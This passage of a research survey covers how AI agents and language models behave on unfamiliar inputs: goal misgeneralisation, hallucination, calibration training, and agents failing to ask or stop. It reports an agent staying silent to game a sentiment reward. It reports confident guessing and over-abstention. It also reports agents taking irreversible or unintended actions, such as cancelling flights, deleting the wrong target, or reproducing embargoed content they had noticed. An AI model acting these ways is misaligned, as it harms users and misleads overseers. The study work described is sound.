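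More data hardly helps. It raises $\Delta$ by making unprecedented events harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real system is an ideal Bayesian, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). With a budget of 20 nats, it used much of the budget early in the conversation to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as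 neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

The agent had learned to stay silent because silence was rewarded, although it might look like a cautious fallback. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and judged the original model better than this agent 89% of the time. An agent with a budget of 10 nats stayed silent less often and lost to the original model 85% of the time. Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that share of real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence.

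The experiment supports the argument's claim that a small budget is enough to cause a lasting switch to simple behaviour that no demonstrator would show. It involved no unprecedented event or dangerous act, and the researchers say it does not directly validate the theorem.

They propose a different imitator that does fall back on caution. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still plausible, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. Suppose one plausible hypothesis gives two actions 90% and 10%, and another gives them 50% each. The imitator takes the first action 50% of the time, takes the second 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 40%. If the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never takes an action that they would never take. Its requests for help also become rare over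 time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Reversion and overconfidence each describe a single output, but an agent can also fail through a sequence of sensible actions that lead to the wrong outcome. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

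Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting competently pursues the wrong goal, differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly. A formal test for the difference compares how probable the agent's path is for something pursuing a goal and for something following an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked to the old location of a moved target, and 7% to an agent that had memorised its route and got stuck.

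The same thing happened without any change of position. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and chests outnumbered keys during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them, although half were useless.

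Neither of the two claims about strange inputs describes these results. A CoinRun level with a displaced coin is unfamiliar in only one respect, and most of the picture still activates the features the agent has learned, so there is little reason to expect its outputs to fall back to a constant. The input is also not far enough from the training data for the theorem by Hein and colleagues to apply. Measuring the agent's confidence would not settle the question either, since the agent can be correctly confident that moving right will get it to the end of the level. The training rewards never distinguished reaching the end from reaching the coin.

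It can be hard to guess what the agent does learn. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated the value of each state. The second part gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases in which it got there, instead of staying where its estimated value was highest.

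Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. This remedy works if the designer knows which features to vary, which was easy in the coin task but would be harder for an agent with a broad range of tasks.

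Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their evidence comes from small networks playing simple games, so it shows that the failure is possible but gives little indication of how common it is in larger systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies this concern to agents that plan with a model of the world. Improving that model would probably make an agent more competent in unfamiliar states, but if its learned idea of reward is wrong, it could also become better at pursuing the wrong goal.

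## Language models asked what they do not know

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts it for a particular use with a much smaller set of examples or rewards. When fine-tuning begins, the model knows enough to answer some of the fine-tuning questions but not others. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that the questions it cannot answer largely determine its default response to other questions beyond its knowledge.

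### The blind guess

For a familiar question, pretraining has already linked the question to its answer, and fine-tuning can build on the link. For an unfamiliar question there is no such link, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what responses to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best response that ignores the question is the blind guess:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

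Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for question $x_i$. The formula has the same form as that for the optimal constant solution (OCS), except that it sums over only the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model learns during fine-tuning to give this response to unfamiliar questions, and continues to do so afterward.

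The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and short trivia questions from TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they showed the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%, and a trivia question did if more than half of 12 sampled answers were wrong. This measure doesn't separate ignorance from false belief, because a question also counts as unfamiliar when the model confidently repeats a popular misconception.

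In the MMLU tests, two models were fine-tuned on different datasets, each half familiar and half unfamiliar questions. The target answers for the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in both datasets. The targets for the unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first dataset, but were half B and half C in the second. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. The OCS for the whole second dataset would be 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D, so the drift toward an even split between B and C suggests that it came from the unfamiliar examples.

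The trivia tests compared models fine-tuned on three sets of targets. The first model, trained on the true answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second, trained to answer "I don't know" to all unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that response instead. The third had the same number of "I don't know" targets attached to random questions, and it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it could have answered. Training a model to admit ignorance therefore works only if those targets are attached to questions it cannot answer, and these questions differ from one model to the next.

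### Changing the default with rewards

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is the behaviour that earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. With four options, a random guess therefore earns on average

$$0.25\times 2+0.75\times(-3)=-1.75.$$

One version also deducted 3 points for abstaining, so guessing was the better choice, while the other had no penalty for abstaining, which made abstaining better. As questions became less familiar, the model penalized for abstaining increasingly guessed at random and the other increasingly abstained. Both started from a model already trained to abstain half the time, so the reward alone determined whether they stopped abstaining on unfamiliar questions or abstained mainly on those.

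The results were similar for trivia, where a blind guess is almost never right. A guess that succeeds once in a hundred tries averages −2.95 points, which is still better than the −3 for abstaining. When abstaining scores 0, answering gives a better average only if the chance of being right is above 60%. As in the photograph task that Kang had studied with other colleagues, whether the default is cautious depends on the score the designer gives for abstaining.

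### Conservative reward models

Checking every statement in a long answer is slow, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the answer's score. Reward models also make blind guesses on unfamiliar answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained some to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the predicted reward for unfamiliar answers approached 1, even for wrong answers, and when all those examples were incorrect, it approached 0.

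The first kind of reward model gives a poor training signal, because reinforcement learning will push a language model toward whatever invented detail earns a high score. To see how much this matters, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and to summarise the plots of books and films. FActScore, an automated checker, split sample texts into separate facts, and each text gained 2 points for each true fact and lost 3 for each false one. The reward models learned to predict these scores.

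The standard and conservative reward models were both built from Llama 2 7B. The standard one was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which can contain true facts that Llama 2 7B has not learned, so it learns to give unfamiliar statements high scores. The conservative one was trained on Llama 2 7B's own texts. Much of what Llama 2 7B writes about things it has not learned is false, so unfamiliar statements in this training data mostly have low scores. The method depends on the reward model having the same knowledge as the model that wrote its training texts.

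The standard reward model greatly overestimated the scores of new texts on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. The table gives the average share of true facts in the resulting texts.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | With standard reward model | With conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

A model can raise this share by writing less, but the two models trained by reinforcement learning produced about the same number of true facts, so the conservative version did better by leaving out false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model with supervised fine-tuning alone invented a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The conservatively trained model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth. More than a third of the facts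 in its biographies were still false.

### Two kinds of unfamiliarity

A question can be unfamiliar to a language model because pretraining did not supply the knowledge to answer it, or because it looks unlike anything in fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on trivia, a question about an obscure footballer has a familiar form, but the model may not have learned the answer in pretraining. A request to shut down a waterworks pump through a command line resembles nothing in the trivia set, even though pretraining probably covered pumps and command lines thoroughly.

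Kang, Wallace and colleagues make this distinction. They expect a model to produce plausible falsehoods when pretraining left a gap in its knowledge, and nonsensical responses when the input falls outside fine-tuning. They tested only the first case, with test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions. Their results are good evidence about how a trivia model answers questions about an obscure footballer, but not direct evidence about the pump request. The model might recognise everything in that request, and then nothing would trigger its learned response to missing knowledge.

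The study also leaves open how models respond to questions that are only partly familiar, as many real questions are. Each of its models was fine-tuned for a single task.

### A default "can't answer" circuit

The experiments on Llama 2 measured outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a default response to unfamiliar names. They built a partial substitute for the network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features led to a given response, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the real model.

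Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". Batkin is an unknown name, so any plausible sport could complete the sentence. When the model was asked the question in its role as an assistant, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in nearly any conversation with the assistant switch this group on, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activity. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

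When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words such as "Underspecified".

The circuit misfires when a name is familiar but the particular fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name activated some of the known-person features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The model replied to the same question about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the study's authors, that it could not confidently name a paper.

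This arrangement resembles the loss-of-signal account of image networks, in which an output falls back on a constant unless the input activates learned features. The Karpathy error is like mistaking a wolf for a dog. In both cases, recognising part of the input suppresses a default that would have been right. The error also occurred on a partly familiar question, the kind that the Llama 2 experiments left unexplained.

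The evidence for the circuit is incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

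Their findings agree with earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who identified features for known and unknown names and showed that these features affect whether a model declines to answer. That work used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and covered only English, as noted in a forum post titled *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*.

### Why a model learns to guess

The pickleball answer is what one should expect from pretraining, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be a terrible predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues proved that a good predictor will make errors by comparing two tasks, generating a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task if one labels as valid every statement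 to which it gives more than a certain probability. The two error rates satisfy

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the error rate in judging an equal mix of valid and false statements. There are $|V|$ possible valid statements and $|E|$ possible false ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability of the statements the model rates as likely with their share of the training text. The usual pretraining loss tends to keep $\delta$ small.

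A model has no information about the birthday of someone who never appears in its training text, so it judges dates no better than chance, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.5. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so if $\delta$ is zero, at least $1-1/364$, or 99.7%, of the dates it generates will be wrong, the same rate as random guessing.

The researchers also derived a minimum error rate for facts with no pattern behind them, based on how often each fact appears. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They do not think this makes false answers inevitable in a finished product. A system could answer from a fixed list and otherwise say "I don't know", but it would no longer reproduce the distribution of ordinary text.

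Fine-tuning could teach this restraint, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives "I don't know" partial credit but may still score it below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

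Under the same scoring, a model trained by reinforcement learning on four-option questions would default to picking a letter when it has no information about the answer, since guessing earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Learned reward models can have a similar bias. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings inherit the preference.

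Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above $t$. Wang and colleagues scored models by the same rule, and the models still almost never abstained, so stating the rule in a prompt is evidently not enough to make them abstain. The proposal might still work if developers trained models to score well under the rule.

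### Reinforcement learning and calibration

The argument about benchmarks concerns incentives, and training experiments provide more direct evidence of their effect. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied the effect under controlled conditions and tested a repair. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, to reason in writing before answering. One version received 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The other also had to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and its reward was

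$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model scores 0.49 points on average by stating 70% confidence and 0.40 by stating 100%. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability $p$, which gives $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

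Some other penalties for inaccurate confidence would not guarantee this. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gave an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and stated 30% confidence, would score about −0.31 on average. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0.

The researchers trained both versions on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They then tested both versions on this dataset and six others, including trivia, mathematics and science questions.

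| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error on the training task, where accuracy rose sharply, but increased it on the other tasks. The resulting model also stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The calibration reward raised this figure to 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on the other tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy.

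Training with the calibration reward lowered the error much more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to do this before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

These tests cover some of what the Llama 2 experiments left out, because a mathematics problem differs in form from the HotpotQA questions used in fine-tuning. Good calibration carried over only partly to the new tasks. The average error of 0.21 was still large, and the researchers found that the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The new tasks all used questions with short answers, so they were much closer to the training task than the waterworks pump is to trivia.

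### How often the latest models decline

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that directly measures guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The test's hallucination rate is

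$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{abstained}},$$

which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get fully right. A separate index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

A model's general ability did not reliably predict whether it would decline questions it could not answer. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a lower hallucination rate, at 26%. A program that abstained on every question would have scored 0 on the index and ranked fourth out of 36 models.

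Later models answer far more factual questions correctly, but some of the most accurate still guess often. On the same test in 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, which implies that it answered 37% of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 86%. The later Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, which implies a rate of about 73%.

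The company removed the easiest questions in October 2026. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have hallucination rates of about 4%, so a recent model from a leading developer can decline to answer nearly every time it doesn't know.

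A high hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a user sees many errors. Claude Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers overall than Claude 4.5 Haiku did on the earlier test, where Haiku did not answer 84% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or about 22% of all questions. But the hallucination rate is the better guide to how a model behaves when it does not know the answer. Comparisons between models are still imperfect, because each is judged on a different set of missed questions. A very knowledgeable model misses few questions, but a larger share of them may be ones on which it has a plausible false belief, and it would have no reason to abstain on those.

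Newer versions do not always abstain more. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and gave more right and more wrong answers. In tests of Claude Opus 5, the company found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Making the model better at recognizing its uncertainty would not by itself fix such cases, because the model was already unsure but its answer did not show it.

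More abstention can also make a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-oss-20B abstained on about half of the questions or more, probably including some they could have answered. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the facts on 38.8% of the questions, but Llama abstained on about 31% and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma abstained on fewer than 3% and was wrong on nearly 59%.

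Yet GPT-5-mini was also among the models that almost never abstained in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Perhaps an unfamiliar name triggers a learned habit of declining, while a hard exam question made of familiar terms does not. This is a guess, because the benchmark did not examine the model's internal features. But the contrast shows that a model's abstention rate on one kind of question does not reliably predict its rate on another.

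## Whether agents know when to stop or ask

An agent working through many steps can go wrong long after it has accepted a task. To stop or ask for help in time, it has to estimate whether its attempt will succeed and act on that estimate.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, this agent could read the project's files but could not edit them or run code. During the work it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In another variant, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the finished change before giving its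 estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The overestimates were more harmful because they barely distinguished successes from failures. The estimates made beforehand ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 62% of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini, where chance is 50%. For the ordinary estimates made afterwards, the figures were 58%, 55% and 51%.

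This is odd, because an ideal forecaster never does worse on average with more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished change draws attention to how plausible the code looks and away from how hard the task is. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent's first estimate was 45%, because it was unsure of the exact name of a setting. The estimate made after seeing plausible code was 82%, and the code failed. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences between early and late estimates is statistically significant, but they are in the same direction for all three models.

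The bug search sometimes exposed a real fault. An ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to another change that failed, a one-line addition to a library catalogue's code. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance.

When most attempts fail, lowering every estimate improves calibration even if the reviewer has found no faults. The researchers therefore compared how far the estimates fell on failures and on successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex the drops were almost equal, at 12 and 11 points, so the prompt had only made the model more pessimistic. A standard statistical correction of its ordinary estimates gave much better calibration, with an error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. But good calibration is not enough, since a forecaster that gave every task 35% would be perfectly calibrated and unable to tell failures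 from successes. For Claude the estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and for Gemini by 18 and 5. These gaps suggest that the search found some real faults, though neither gap is significant on its own.

Consulting several models would not have helped much. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and they were right about only 13% of those.

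Agents' estimates of their chance of success, made during the work, were a poor guide to when to stop. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell at least as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. A rule that stopped the agent when its estimate dropped would have ended attempts that went on to succeed as well as ones that failed.

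### Accepting or declining contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested whether models act on their estimates of success in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of any contract it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting or declining every contract, and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could solve.

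Every model still overestimated its chances after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its estimates separated feasible tasks from infeasible ones no better than before, so the gain came from accepting fewer contracts.

Barkan and colleagues then looked for the cut-off in stated confidence that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. They let the cut-off vary with the model's profit so far, and it matched nearly all of the decisions. At the cut-off $p_T$, an agent that has earned $w$ dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

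$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w),$$

where $u(w)$ is the value the agent places on having $w$ dollars. An agent indifferent to risk would use a cut-off of 50%. A cut-off of 70% implies that gaining a dollar matters only three sevenths as much to the agent as losing one. By this measure all the models were averse to risk.

The models took too many bad contracts because they overestimated their chances of success. Being more selective helps only if their estimates distinguish the contracts they can complete from those they can't. Suppose an agent accepts a contract only if it estimates its chance of success above 70%, and it estimates 85% for every contract although it can complete only half. It accepts them all and earns nothing. If its designer raises the cut-off to 90%, it declines them all and still earns nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could profit from being more selective because its estimates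 partly distinguished the contracts it could complete.

The evidence that the choices were rational has two weaknesses. Each model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so the estimate may have influenced the decision. The researchers also treat a $u(w)$ that rises with $w$ as a sign of rationality, but under this formula any cut-off between 0 and 100% produces a rising function. The useful finding is that each model kept to a consistent cut-off.

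The stakes were also always $1, so the experiment does not show whether models would require more certainty when a mistake cost more. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models required hardly any more certainty when the stakes were higher.

### Hard tasks, failing attempts and unfamiliar inputs

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and models that reasoned at length were no better than the rest.

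The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell, unlike those for the Sonnet models, possibly because a separate agent judged its work using a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion, while the Sonnet models judged their own. Neither pattern reliably indicates when an agent should stop.

Recognising a hard task is different from noticing that the current attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separated these abilities by comparing several attempts at the same task. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to estimate, at each step, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed, and rewarded estimates that matched the eventual outcome. In a text simulation of household tasks, the training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

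The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling successful attempts from failing ones at the same task. Such training may therefore help an agent decide whether to start more than it helps it decide when to give up. Part of the apparent skill can also come from simple cues. In a related test on recorded attempts, step number and output length together predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence did in two of three environments.

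Neither ability is the same as recognising an unfamiliar input. A bug in a Python project can be very hard to fix even if the model has trained on thousands of similar projects, and an easy task can come in a format the model has never seen. None of these experiments measured how far the tasks were from the training data, so the overconfidence they found is weak evidence about whether a model's outputs revert to a default on unfamiliar inputs.

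### Search raises confidence, code can lower it

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without a tool, one with a tool and a prompt explaining it, and one trained with the tool through reinforcement learning. The table gives each version's average confidence on questions that all three answered wrongly.

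| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| MATH-500 | Running code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Running code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |

A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, even if it doesn't contain the answer. A program can crash or print an absurd number, which gives the model a reason for doubt. This explanation is plausible, but the search and code tests also used different kinds of question. The comparison covers only one small model, whose confidence in wrong answers was close to 90% even with code.

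Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state better confidence. They saw a problem with the reward that Damani and colleagues had used, under which a right answer with 0% confidence earns the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. An agent might then settle for failing and admitting it. Their alternative keeps the two apart. With stated confidence $q$, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{for a right answer,}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{for a wrong answer.}\end{cases}$$

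A right answer now always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If $\beta_1=\beta_2$, the expected reward is highest when $q$ equals the true chance of being right. Unequal weights would reward an agent for misstating its confidence. For example, if $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 67%. The method reduced calibration error by up to 68% compared with other training methods, at similar accuracy.

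### Asking about incomplete instructions

A person told to "delete the old branch" who finds three old branches would normally ask which one. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents do the same. They wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 operations tasks, varying how clearly they identified the action, how clearly they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Within each task, the files, tools and correct action stayed the same. The agents could run commands without a person's approval.

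Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but many still guessed. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest descriptions, only 9% of such runs were correct and within bounds, and in 75% the agent changed something the user had not meant it to change.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas a dangerous command with a clear target does not. If that is right, asking depends on noticing missing information, and high stakes alone may not prompt an agent to ask.

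How often agents asked also varied greatly with the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model with context and runs its tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs under one harness and 45% under another, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs under its maker's harness and 11% under another, where it more often stopped after writing a plan. The researchers suspect the difference comes from a built-in tool for questioning the user, but they did not test this.

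Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the goal, context or rules of 48 tasks or made them vague, then tested versions of GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 under four harnesses. On average across these conditions, agents asked for clarification in about 27% of runs under one harness and 9–11% under the other three.

Missing rules had the most worrying effect, because the work looked finished. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks and obeyed the rules in 98.7% of runs. Without the rules, they completed 77.5% of tasks but broke a rule in every completed run. This is a harsh test, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't been told and may see no sign that one exists. The condition with ambiguous rules is fairer, and agents complied in 47% of those runs.

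Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. When the goal was missing, the estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When rules were missing or ambiguous, it rose by only about 3 percentage points, because the agents had seldom asked.

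### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Scoring agents only on how often they ask questions would reward an agent that asks about everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. An agent scored on a pair only if it did the first task and declined or asked about the second, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

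Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs of sound and flawed tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 59.4%. On average, models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59% of the flawed ones. Doing the sound task well did not predict stopping on its flawed partner, so better task performance alone is unlikely to make models stop when they should. Models were also no more likely to stop when a task involved changing something, such as sending money or deleting a file, than when it only required a report.

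When the flaw became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it. The agent may have overlooked this information in some of these runs, but in others it clearly noticed it. GPT-5.4 mentioned that a document was labelled confidential and embargoed, then reproduced the protected content anyway. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

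*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found a similar delay in Qwen3.5-27B. When a request to cancel something matched two records, the model often cancelled one of them. In one setting, 63% of the runs in which it did so ended with a message that mentioned the other match, after the irreversible cancellation had gone through.

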